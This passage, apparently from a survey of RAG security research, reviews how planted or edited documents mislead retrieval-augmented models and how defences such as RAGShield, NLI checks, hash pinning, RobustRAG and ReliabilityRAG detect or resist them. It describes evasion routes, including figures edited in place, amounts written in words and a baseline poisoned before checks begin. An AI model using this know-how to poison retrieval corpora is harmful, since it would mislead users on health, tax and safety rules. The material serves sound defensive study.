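Retrieving 20 passages instead of five did not lower the overall rate at which the model accepted the false claim, which stayed at about 60%. The model accepted the claim less often when the planted document was retrieved, in 63% of cases, but the retriever returned that document more often, 95% of the time. The collection held only one correct document for each question, so the additional passages probably added little support for the correct answer.

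Filters that look for suspicious writing also did badly. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to identify poisoned documents, it flagged no genuine ones but caught only 2.6% of those produced by the attack.

They also tested GPT-5 thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, with two planted pages. They published the pages on their own website, styled as a specialist news service, and added them to the results that the model could consult. One page was about a plane crash in Pennsylvania. Reuters had reported that five people on board were injured. The planted page reported no injuries on board and two injured pedestrians, and cited a nonexistent press release from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator.

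GPT-5 identified the conflict and accepted the planted page's account, on the grounds that the page cited official sources. It dismissed the Reuters report as an early account of a developing story. In the other case, about US sanctions, it cited the planted page alongside reputable sources and repeated the page's false description of the sanctions' legal basis, even though it had access to the Treasury's own page.

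The researchers chose only two cases, which is too few to give a success rate, and their pages did not have to rank in a real search. Still, the plane crash case fits the order that Schuster and colleagues found. Under that order, an unknown website should count for less than Reuters, but a statement credited to a government agency should count for more. GPT-5 seems to have judged the page by the source it cited rather than by who published it. A system that looked for the press release on the FAA's own website would not have found it.

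### False health advice without a rival

A false document may not need credentials to mislead a model that is given nothing else. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence in the Health Domain* (2025), using 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other health topics. Human assessors had labelled real web documents on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added false documents from earlier work, in which a language model had inverted the facts in helpful pages, reworded harmful ones or written new pages.

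In the main experiment, six models answered each question while given one document at a time. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged whether each answer agreed with the medical evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the evidence when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document supplied | GPT-5, general health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 |
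|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.7 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| Harmful, from the web | 43.4 | 80.2 | 37.7 | 70.3 |
| Helpful page with facts inverted | 37.1 | 82.9 | 34.5 | 78.8 |
| False page written from scratch | 2.6 | 31.1 | 4.4 | 19.2 |

GPT-5 correctly answered about four in five general health questions without any document, but one page written from scratch misled it almost every time. Pages of this kind did far more damage than real misinformation from the web. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a model writing from scratch can be more fluent and confident because it does not have to follow an existing text. Such a page also addresses the exact question, while a page found on the web may address it only in passing.

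The models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 much better. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have given the subject special attention in later training because misinformation about it was widespread. If so, the resistance depends on what a model has already learned and offers little protection on obscure subjects or recent facts.

The user's wording also affected accuracy. Some versions of each question assumed the wrong answer, for example by saying that the user's doctor had recommended a treatment that does not work. Without any document, these versions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on general health from 88.9% to 66.7%. With a helpful document, its accuracy on them was 93.0%, so good evidence largely made up for the misleading wording.

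Helpful evidence also protected GPT-4.1 when retrieved alongside false documents, and their order made little difference. An attacker therefore gains most on questions where the retriever finds no reliable page.

### Letting a model score credibility

An operator can also ask a second model to rate the credibility of retrieved material before the first one answers. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for individual claims. The system breaks each document into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, an award and the year they won it. A model uses its own knowledge to rate each statement from 0 to 10. The system then combines this rating (weighted 0.6) with the statement's similarity to the question (weighted 0.4) and builds a chain of evidence from the highest-scoring statements.

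Splitting documents in this way helps against the attacks described above because it removes much of the text surrounding a false claim, including any professional tone and some endorsements, before the model rates the claim. An attacker could still try to get an endorsement extracted as a separate statement.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on questions that require facts from several documents, with one planted document per question. They compared two ways of setting the credibility scores. In the ideal setting, every Wikipedia document received 10 and every planted document 1, which requires knowing in advance which documents are false. In the realistic setting, the model GLM-4-Flash assigned the scores. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B then answered exactly right on three question sets.

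| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no planted document | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| No defence, one planted document | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Scores given in the prompt, ideal | 48.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 |
| Scores given in the prompt, model-assigned | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| ReliableRAG, model-assigned scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

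ReliableRAG with ideal scores did better than an undefended system with no planted document, probably because the chains of evidence also make the questions easier. With model-assigned scores, it kept between half and two-thirds of its improvement over the undefended system, and on HotPotQA it was only about two points ahead of telling the model each document's score. A variant that used the statements to select whole documents fell from 55.1% to 32.3% on the same dataset, because selecting a document for one credible statement also includes its false ones.

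The scores were far from ideal. Given one Wikipedia document and one planted document, GLM-4-Flash would rate the Wikipedia document higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For individual statements, the figure was 67%. The second figure probably understates the model's ability, because planted documents also contain true statements and the test counted high scores for those as mistakes.

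Jiang and colleagues compared three scorers in a simplified version of the system that used the 20 best statements without building chains. On HotPotQA, accuracy was 34.4% with GLM-4-Flash, 41.3% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (released in 2026) and 47.5% with ideal scores. The newer model thus closed about half of the gap between GLM-4-Flash and ideal scores on HotPotQA, and roughly two-thirds and nine-tenths of it on the other two question sets.

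These tests suit a scorer that judges from its own knowledge, because they ask about facts from Wikipedia that it may well have seen in training. The tax question does not suit such a scorer. If its training ended before the October 2024 announcement, it has no basis for preferring $15,000 to $15,500. If its training ended between the announcement and the change in the law, it might score the outdated $15,000 high and the correct $15,750 low.

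## Detecting contradiction with an authoritative source

For recent facts such as the tax deduction, the operator may have an official document to compare new text with. Researchers have compared the embeddings of the two documents, used an NLI model to check a claim against a trusted passage, and looked up a document's figures in a table of verified values.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
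|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity band | The vectors of a new document and a trusted one | A flag if their similarity lies between two limits | Whether the documents agree |
| NLI | A trusted passage and a claim or answer | Probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality | Claims the passage does not cover, and errors in the passage itself |
| Verified values | Figures extracted from a document, and a table of known figures | A match, a mismatch or no entry | Figures the program fails to extract, figures outside the table, and false claims without figures |

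### The similarity band

Besides verifying signatures, the first version of Patil's RAGShield ran three embedding-based checks on each new document at ingestion. The contradiction check flagged a document if its similarity to an authoritative document was between 0.55 and 0.92. Presumably, a lower score means a different subject and a higher score means a near copy, so a score in this range suggests the same subject with different content. The corroboration check flagged a document if too few existing documents had a similarity to it above 0.75. The magnitude check measured the distance between vectors, not the size of any figure, and flagged a document that was too far from the centre of its topic.

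Suppose the trusted document is the IRS announcement of the $15,000 deduction. A newspaper article that explains it accurately in its own words and a blog post that gives the false figure of $15,500 both have a similarity of 0.80 to the announcement. The contradiction check flags both, because its similarity band detects a shared topic rather than a disagreement. If an insider copies the announcement and changes only the figure, the check would let the copy through. Patil later measured a similarity of 0.9997 for a sentence altered this way, which is above the check's upper limit of 0.92.

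The other two checks don't solve this problem. The altered copy has almost the same vector as the genuine announcement, so it has much the same neighbours and is about as close to the centre of the topic. But a genuine document on a new subject has few neighbours. Patil describes the checks as redundant, which suggests that one flag is enough to stop a document. If so, RAGShield could stop both accurate articles on subjects that the authorities cover and documents on subjects that nobody has covered yet.

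In the revised version of the paper, Patil gives a mathematical reason for the blind spot. Many encoders split a document into *n* tokens, which are words or parts of words, compute a vector for each and average them. If a figure takes up *t* tokens, replacing it moves the document's vector by a limited amount:

distance ≤ (*t*/*n*) × *B*

*B* is the largest change in any one token's vector. For a three-token figure in a 300-token document, the document's vector shifts by at most 1% of *B*. The formula does not include the difference between the old and new figures, so changing $15,000 to $65,000 may move the document's vector no further than changing it to $15,001.

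The proof has a gap because, in modern encoders, each token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so replacing a figure also changes the vectors of the words around it. The measurements still support the conclusion. Patil made 174 pairs by altering figures in 12 government-style passages, and the mean similarity within a pair was 0.9989 with one encoder and 0.9979 with another. Raising one deduction by $50,000 left the similarity at 0.9998.

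Better encoders might narrow the gap for some kinds of number. In tests by Deng and colleagues, encoders built from language models were right 56% of the time on average, against 51% for an older type, and one reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8. But the best of these newer encoders reached only 53% on numbers with a comma, such as 3,035, which is how tax deductions are usually written.

### RAGShield's test results

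Patil tested the first version on 500 passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. For three of the five kinds of attack, the table gives the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded. It also includes Patil's simplified simulations of two rival defences, RobustRAG and RAGDefender. RobustRAG answers the question from each passage separately and combines the answers, while RAGDefender removes retrieved passages that stand out from the rest.

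| Attack | No defence | Signature check only | Content checks only | Full RAGShield | RobustRAG, simulated | RAGDefender, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds documents | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Insider who adds fake corroborating documents | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 |

The last attack looks the hardest to stop, because the insider knows how RAGShield works. The fake corroborating documents give the false document more neighbours, which should satisfy the corroboration check. They don't change the false document's similarity to the authoritative one, and Patil credits the contradiction check with stopping the attack. But that check responds to a shared topic, so it might well have flagged a true document on the same subject.

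The attacks were also weak, as the most successful one worked on only 26 of the 200 questions when there was no defence. Even if each of the 63 attack documents had targeted a different question, more than two-thirds of the questions would have had none. Zou and colleagues planted five documents for every question and succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the table, the simulated RobustRAG stopped both insider attacks completely, which contradicts Patil's conclusion that RAGShield did better against them.

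Attack success and false positives stayed at zero when Patil changed the weight of the trust tiers, the corroboration threshold (from 0.55 to 0.90) or the magnitude threshold (from 0.50 to 0.90). Patil takes this as a sign that the defence is robust. It could equally mean that these settings hardly mattered because another part of the system was stopping every attack. The obvious candidate is the 0.55–0.92 band, whose limits Patil did not vary.

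The false-positive rate of zero is surprising, since many accurate documents should fall inside the band. Patil seems to have counted false positives over the 200 questions, because the reported margin of error, 0–2%, fits a sample of that size. Patil does not appear to have put a set of genuine new documents through the checks, so the rate gives little indication of how many genuine documents an operator would lose.

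Patil's later work gives a better measure of the embedding checks, which missed 79 of 100 manipulated figures in a synthetic collection of 1,012 passages. They missed every figure edited in place but caught most of those swapped for a figure from the wrong year, probably because the year in the text had changed too.

### Edited documents and a poisoned baseline

The in-place edits described earlier succeeded on 17.5% of questions because RAGShield treats the documents already in the index as its baseline and never checks them. Running the same checks on edited documents would not solve the problem, because their mean similarity to the originals is 0.9964. The contradiction check would pass them as near copies even if it compared each with its own original. To detect these edits, the system needs to compare the exact text or the figures.

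The baseline can also contain poison before RAGShield is installed. Patil tested this by poisoning part of the collection in advance.

| Share of baseline already poisoned | Poisoned documents | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 0–4 | 0.0% |
| 5% | 11 | 5.7% |
| 10% | 22 | 12.9% |
| 15% | 34 | 12.9% |
| 20% | 45 | 12.9% |

These percentages come from a small test. The margins of error imply about 70 questions, so 5.7% is four successes and 12.9% is nine. The result still makes sense, because once the baseline contains false documents, a new document that repeats their claim has neighbours and lies close to the centre of its topic. A patient attacker could therefore benefit from planting a few documents before the operator starts checking.

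### Natural language inference

An NLI model processes two texts together, so it can use details that are lost when an encoder compresses each text into one vector. The similarity band flagged both the blog's $15,500 and the newspaper's accurate restatement of the IRS announcement. With the announcement as the premise (the text taken as true), a good NLI model should classify the blog's figure as a contradiction and the newspaper's restatement as an entailment.

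In practice, the premise has to be about the same subject as the claim, because an NLI model can mistake unrelated text for a contradiction. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a common NLI model, BART-large-MNLI, to compare retrieved documents with a system's answer. The model gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. They therefore counted only entailment when scoring an answer and added other signals to detect poison, including contradictions between documents, suspicious phrases and documents that differed from the rest.

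Tests of the combined system used general-knowledge questions, with Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers. Each run had about 15 poisoned samples and 85 clean ones. The system caught all the documents containing planted instructions, 53% of those with an added contradictory statement and 20% of those with misleading qualifiers. It caught none of the documents in which a name or number had been swapped for another. With the NLI score alone, the system caught no poisoned documents in a mixed set of attacks, because a poisoned document can fully support a poisoned answer.

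The system did better at finding replaced names and numbers in a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, where it caught seven of 12 altered rules (58%). It also raised 17 false alarms, so only 29% of its alarms were correct. It missed every rule with an added contradiction or a misleading qualifier. Giri and colleagues conclude that catching such changes requires outside knowledge, such as a structured database of facts.

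An answer's style also affected its score. Qwen 3.5 35B often hedged its answers, which lowered the entailment scores and caused 21 to 23 false alarms on the 85 clean samples. Checking individual claims instead of whole answers would reduce this problem, because the system could first remove phrases such as "based on the provided context". It would still need to find the right trusted passage for each claim.

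Giri and colleagues measured only detection. An operator also has to decide what the system should do after it detects a contradiction, since the model may still repeat the false claim.

### Tables of verified values

Patil's revised version of RAGShield compares figures directly. It turns each figure into a four-part record: the thing described, the group it applies to, the value and the unit. The false tax claim becomes (standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars). RAGShield finds figures with text patterns, then uses 120 more patterns, written for government documents, to identify what the figures describe. If a sentence does not name its subject, RAGShield takes the subject from a nearby sentence.

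The program then searches a registry of earlier claims for the same item. If it finds no exact match, it looks for a similar item with the same unit and then for a nearby value. It leaves out claims from the same source and labels the new one according to how the others compare:

- **Verified** if at least two other sources cover the item and more than 80% of them agree.
- **Suspicious** if none of them agree. A single source that gives a different value is enough for this label.
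- **Disputed** if some agree and others do not.
- **Unverified** if there is no other source, or only one and it agrees.

When a retrieved passage contains a suspicious or disputed claim, the system replaces the passage with the most trusted one that gives the consensus value. If the registry records a value of $15,000 from three sources, a page that gives $15,500 is suspicious no matter how closely its wording matches the original.

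Patil built the registry from the collection itself, giving more weight to trusted sources, so the registry is only as reliable as the documents in the collection. A table that an operator copies from official publications and stores separately would be a stronger trust anchor, but somebody would have to maintain it.

On 2,742 passages from real IRS publications, the system stopped all 430 attacks, while an embedding check let 82% through. Patil counted any manipulation the defence did not block as a successful attack, so the success rate with no defence was 100%. In a small test of complete answers, the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama gave the false figure on all eight questions without the defence and the correct one on seven with it.

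Patil also derived a minimum probability of detection:

*P*(detected) ≥ *r* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Here *r* is the share of figures that the program extracts, *p* is the share of its extractions that are correct, and *k* is the number of independent sources in the registry. With *r* = 1, *p* = 0.833 and *k* = 3, the minimum detection rate is 99.5%. The values of *r* and *p* come from only 12 passages containing 25 figures, and the formula assumes that extraction errors in different sources are unrelated. In a separate test with three clean sources, the system detected 83% of the manipulations, well below that minimum.

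The system's weak point is extracting figures from text. Patil ran 139 tests with attacks designed to evade the system, and 43 succeeded, all because the program failed to recognise the false figure, for instance when the amount was written in words. Whenever the program extracted a figure, the comparison with the registry caught the manipulation. A language model might extract figures in more formats than fixed patterns can, but Patil did not test this.

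The false-positive test again left out the difficult cases. Patil used 100 Wikipedia passages without any government figures, so the system had nothing to compare and raised no alarms. It also correctly distinguished genuine annual updates from unauthorised changes in all eight tests of that ability, but eight is too few to show how it would handle a year's worth of new tax documents.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a separate defence with three layers and treats Patil's value check as a possible fourth. Combining them is sensible, because checking values against a table of figures can't detect a false claim that contains no figures, such as "you no longer need receipts".

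### A test on building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) compares a verified table, an NLI check and a list of approved documents in one system. The system used LightRAG, an open-source program in which a language model extracts a graph of entities and relations from the documents. LightRAG retrieves facts from this graph as well as passages from the documents. The system used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to answer 150 questions about official guidance on UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

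In the comparison of defences, the attacker planted five passages for each of 72 questions. In them, the attacker claimed that a conflicting rule applied, rather than giving a different value for the rule in question. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the false value, omitted every correct one and was not a refusal. The table gives percentages over three runs and counts refusals as wrong answers.

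| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Verified table | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| NLI check | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| List of approved documents | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 92.3 |

The verified table made no measurable difference. Its 145 entries covered only about half of the 150 questions, and most of the false passages contained no number that could conflict with the table. The check also removed only conflicting relations from the graph, so the model still received the planted passages. Any one of these limitations might explain the failure, so the result doesn't show that a more complete table applied to the passages themselves would fail.

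An adaptive attacker tried to exploit gaps in the table by moving the false value to a neighbouring quantity that the table did not cover, which was possible for only 32 of the 72 questions. Even with no defence, this attack succeeded in only one of 96 attempts, compared with 34 of 216 for the ordinary attack, probably because a false value for a neighbouring quantity does not answer the user's question. No experiment tested this attack against the table alone. When all three defences were active, the list of approved documents had already kept the planted passages from the model. The gaps therefore remain a plausible weakness that nobody has measured properly.

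The NLI check reduced attacks mostly by refusing to answer. It withheld an answer unless the cited evidence entailed every sentence and contradicted none. In the main experiment, it never found a contradiction, and all its refusals came from neutral verdicts. An operator who looked only at the attack success rate would have mistaken these refusals for detection. LightRAG cites whole files, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm anything. NLI might do much better with more precise citations.

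The check also passed wrong answers when the evidence was poisoned. Without the list of approved documents, 115 wrong answers passed, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. The NLI model scored those answers higher than correct ones, with means of 0.74 and 0.64, because the planted passages did support them. NLI therefore needs a premise that is trusted for some reason other than the answer citing it.

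### Pinning, rechecking and withdrawing documents

The most effective defence in this test used document hashes and did not examine claims. The operator recorded a hash of each approved document, and the system ranked passages from unlisted or altered documents too low to reach the model. Patil recommends the same approach, known as hash pinning, against in-place edits because changing even one digit alters the hash.

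A hash shows only that a document has changed since the operator approved it. Pinning a document that was already poisoned keeps the misinformation in place, and a publisher's correction looks like tampering until somebody approves it. Patil therefore also recommends regularly comparing documents with the publisher's current versions and requiring new approval for every change, but did not test either measure.

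The approved list had another gap in LightRAG. In every attack that still succeeded with the list in place, the model cited no planted passage. In two cases that He examined closely, the false claim had reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which do not record their source documents. Genuine information also got through this way. When the collection included a real 2026 amendment that was missing from the list, the system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly. It answered 16 correctly when the amendment was listed and three when it was absent from the collection. A system without a graph would probably have lost most of those correct answers. Checking documents before indexing would keep unapproved material out of the graph, but the operator would then have to approve genuine amendments promptly.

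A system that publishes new documents immediately needs a way to limit the damage while checks are pending. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, let users retrieve a new document for a fixed period and hide it if it has not passed the checks by then. The longest time that an unchecked document stays visible is

visible time ≤ time limit + time needed to hide it

The timer runs separately from the checks, so a backlog does not extend the limit. In simulations with a backlog, this reduced the median number of times the system retrieved poisoned documents from 34 to seven. Checking every document before release eliminated this exposure, but genuine documents took 6.3 seconds to appear instead of 3 milliseconds. A few seconds hardly matter for tax guidance, so checking first seems better unless the checks need a person and take days.

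The time limit does not help if a check wrongly approves a poisoned document. Xu and colleagues assume that even a trusted publisher may be compromised, so they require a document to pass a content check as well as a source check. They also store the source, version and upload batch of every passage. If an operator discovers that someone has stolen a publisher's credentials, the system can hide everything from that publisher at once without rebuilding the index. A withdrawal can leave related poison in place if it is too narrow, or remove genuine documents if it is too broad. The operator also has to keep the withdrawal record for as long as old backups exist, because restoring a backup without it could bring the poison back.

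### When the authority is wrong or out of date

A contradiction shows that two documents disagree, but not which one is wrong. After the 2025 deduction rose to $15,750, the earlier IRS announcement contradicted every correct page. An NLI check that used the announcement as its premise would flag the new figure, and a hash would confirm that the outdated text was authentic.

Patil's registry would have the same problem. If all its earlier sources gave $15,000, the system would treat the first page with $15,750 as suspicious and replace it with one that gave the old figure. A separate part of RAGShield treats October and November as the normal months for IRS changes and sends changes at other times for manual review. That review could catch the mistake if the system had not already replaced the correct page.

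Genuine amendments can cause errors even without an attacker. In tests on two larger collections that contained the 2026 amendments to the building regulations, the system answered questions about dates and editions. With each collection, it presented a rule that was not yet in force as current in one of five relevant answers. With the larger of the two, it cited the amendment but left out the start date.

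An attacker can exploit this confusion by inventing an amendment. Three test cases included a planted notice saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a value, such as the width of a stair or the height of a guard rail. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original. Many also gave the original value, so the automatic scoring marked them correct or partly correct, even though a reader would have followed the false one.

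To handle such cases, he suggests that a verified table also record the legal document behind each value and the date it takes effect. For the tax example, the table would mark $15,000 as superseded and list $15,750 for the 2025 tax year, with the new law as its source. A planted page that described $15,500 as an update would fail, however it was worded, unless the operator had received a matching notice through an authenticated channel.

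A table of figures taken from an authority cannot correct the authority's own mistakes. If the IRS published a wrong figure, the table would contain it and the checks would flag accurate pages. An operator would be more likely to notice the error if the system alerted a person when several other reputable sources disagreed with the table, instead of automatically replacing the pages that disagreed.

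## Counting agreement among retrieved documents

When no official document covers a question, a system can still compare the retrieved documents. The simplest way is majority voting. The language model answers the question from each document separately, and the system returns the most common answer. A planted document can then change only one vote, however persuasive it is. In the tax example, six passages produce $15,000 and the four planted ones produce $15,500, so the system returns the correct figure.

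### Voting with a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) turned this idea into RobustRAG, the first RAG defence with a mathematical guarantee against planted documents. It is a point of comparison for later defences of this kind.

The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. Suppose an attacker can insert up to *k*′ passages into the *k* that the retriever returns. The insertions push out at most the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine passages, so the top *k* − *k*′ genuine passages stay. No attack of this size can change the result if, among those passages,

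votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

because the attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. With ten passages and four insertions, six genuine passages remain. If all six give $15,000, the lead is six votes and the answer is safe. If five give $15,000 and one gives the previous year's figure, the lead is only four, and four planted votes for the old figure would produce a tie. Honest mistakes therefore weaken the guarantee before anyone plants a document.

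Calculating the guarantee requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. Researchers have these for test questions, but an operator does not have them for a live question, where the retrieved passages may already be poisoned. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that a system is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. With Mistral-7B and one corrupted passage in ten, certified accuracy was 71% on 100 multiple-choice questions about the news, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack.

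Voting is harder when the model answers in its own words, because a program may not recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It extracts the distinct keywords from each separate answer, keeps the frequent ones and asks the model to answer the question from those keywords alone. For short answers, a keyword survives if its count is at least

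min(0.2 × *n*, 3)

where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". If all ten passages produce answers, the threshold is two, so one planted passage cannot introduce a new figure but two can. If only five do, the threshold is one and every keyword survives. The false figure then reaches the model alongside the true one, and the model has to choose between them.

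To certify a question, the researchers sort the keywords into those that always survive, those that never can, and those whose survival the attacker controls. They generate an answer for every possible combination of surviving keywords and certify the question only if all the answers are correct. A second version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model writes its answer. For each possible next word, it adds up the probabilities the model gives after reading each passage separately, so one passage can change a word's total by at most 1.

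With one corrupted passage in ten, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had certified accuracy on short answers of 31–38% for news questions and 26–36% for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Real attacks did less damage than the worst case. A PoisonedRAG-style attack on Mistral-7B succeeded on 80% of the news questions without the defence and on 11–15% with it. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupted.

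Xiang and colleagues point out that malicious passages must be fewer than the genuine passages that help answer the question, not just fewer than half of all the passages retrieved. Shen and colleagues checked Google results for three question sets and found the correct answer, word for word, in only 19–31% of the retrieved texts. These figures are probably too low because they are based on the short snippets on the results page, which often cut off the relevant part. Even so, if only three of ten results contain the answer, four planted passages can outvote them.

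### The largest consistent set

Keywords also lose most of what a document contains, which matters for long answers. ReliabilityRAG, the defence by Shen and colleagues, uses the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust, then gives the model those documents in full. It works as follows:

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. The system drops documents that produce "I don't know".
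2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5, the system links the two documents.
3. The links form a contradiction graph. The system searches it for the largest set of documents with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set.
4. If several sets are equally large, search rank breaks the tie. The system compares the highest-ranked document in each set, then the next highest, until it finds a difference.
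5. The language model answers the question from the chosen documents.

In a presentation of the method, the example question is which smartphone sold best in the United States in 2023. Two documents produce the answer "iPhone 14", one produces "iPhone" and two planted ones produce "fakePhone". The NLI model does not treat "iPhone" as contradicting "iPhone 14", so the three genuine documents form the largest set. A program that compared exact wording would have counted three different answers.

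The tie-breaking rule gives great weight to the first result, so a set containing documents 1, 9 and 10 beats one containing 2, 3 and 4. An attacker who reaches the top position therefore wins every tie, while one who can reach only the lower positions usually loses.

Ten documents require 45 comparisons and a search through 1,024 possible sets. Twenty documents have about a million possible sets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds. The paper cites the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that exact searches take exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the argument has lost its support. Brute force is still practical for small *k*.

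In the tax example, an accurate NLI model links each of the six honest passages to each of the four planted ones, making 24 links, and finds no links within either group. The largest set without links consists of the six honest passages, so the language model's final prompt does not include the planted figure.

Now suppose someone asks the question after the 2025 law raised the deduction. Three honest pages give the new figure of $15,750, three give the outdated $15,000, and the four planted passages give $15,500. The NLI model marks the three groups as contradicting one another, so a consistent set can include only one of them, and the largest such set contains the planted passages. The system answers $15,500, even though the attacker controls fewer than half the documents and the NLI model has made no mistakes. Search rank cannot help because there is no tie to break.

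Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a consistent majority. They suggest a future version could detect several large sets and either present each view or ask the user a question. In the second example, that version could report three competing figures. This would be safer than choosing $15,500, but it would let an attacker turn a clear answer into a disputed one.

### What the theorem guarantees

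The first of the paper's two guarantees is that the largest set is exactly the set of honest documents if the NLI model is perfect and fewer than half the documents are planted. Perfect here means that the model finds no contradictions among the honest documents and a contradiction between every honest document and every planted one. The outdated tax pages break the condition that honest documents don't contradict each other, because they really do contradict the current ones.

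The main theorem allows for errors. Let *m* = *k* − *k*′ be the number of honest documents. The theorem requires that

- *k*′ ≤ *k*/5, so at most one fifth of the documents are corrupted;
- ε₁ < μ/*m*, where ε₁ is the highest probability that the NLI model finds a false contradiction between two honest answers;
- ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1)/((1 + δ)*em*), where ε₂ is the highest probability that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a planted one.

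Here μ and δ are constants, with μ between 0 and ½ and δ between 0 and 1. For large enough *k*, the probability that the chosen set contains no planted document is then at least 1 − *e*^(−O(*k*)), so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

With 20 documents, four of them planted, and μ = ¼, the limits are about 1.6% for false contradictions and 25% for missed ones. The limit on false contradictions is strict and gets stricter with more documents, because the number of honest pairs grows faster than the number of documents.

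The theorem guarantees little for a typical list of ten results. Its proof adds the probabilities of two kinds of failure, one of which is that false contradictions break up the honest set. With two planted documents in ten, the proof can at best show that the probability of this failure alone is no more than about 56%. Shen and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones. In these simulations, the risk of selecting a planted document stayed near zero up to about three planted documents in ten, or seven in twenty.

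Both the proof and the simulation treat errors on different pairs as independent. In practice, honest documents often produce the same short answer, so a model that misses one contradiction will probably miss them all. If it fails to detect that $15,500 contradicts $15,000, it will make the same error with all six honest passages, and the largest set will include the four planted ones too. The true risk may therefore be much higher than in the simulation.

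### Results with real models

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved documents, one of which contained a planted falsehood. Scores for the first two question sets are percentages of correct answers, while the biographies have a quality score out of 100. GPT-4o judged all the answers.

| Question set | Defence | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
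|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | None | 77 | 45 | 55 |
| News questions | RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 |
| News questions | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
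| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the undefended system's accuracy when there was no attack. RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies because of its keywords, and on Natural Questions it did slightly worse than the undefended system even under attack. These figures measure the answers and don't count the genuine documents that the NLI check discarded. Those discards can matter a great deal, since *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) found that false-positive rates differed more than a hundredfold among defences with near-zero miss rates.

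Contradiction detection may explain only part of ReliabilityRAG's success. In a test with Mistral-7B on the news questions, Shen and colleagues randomly reversed half the NLI verdicts, which made them uninformative. The planted document contained an instruction to the model instead of a false statement. When that document ranked tenth, accuracy was 12% without a defence, 51% with the random verdicts and 60% with the real ones. Much of the gain probably came from giving the model fewer documents, which often excluded the planted one by chance. The real verdicts mattered more when the planted document ranked first, with accuracy at 49% without a defence, 55% with random verdicts and 68% with real ones.

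The researchers also tested larger attacks with Mistral-7B. They first replaced every irrelevant document with a reworded copy of one that contained the correct answer, so the honest documents agreed far more than they would in a normal search. When four of the ten documents were attacked, leaving an honest majority, accuracy on the news questions was still only about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG.

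Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, ran a harder test with Qwen2.5-7B and five retrieved passages, up to three of them planted to support the same falsehood. They counted only questions for which the retriever returned at least one planted passage. The attack succeeded on 57.6% of these without a defence and on 51.2% with either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. The two defences produced the same results on these short answers. When there was no attack, both lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%.

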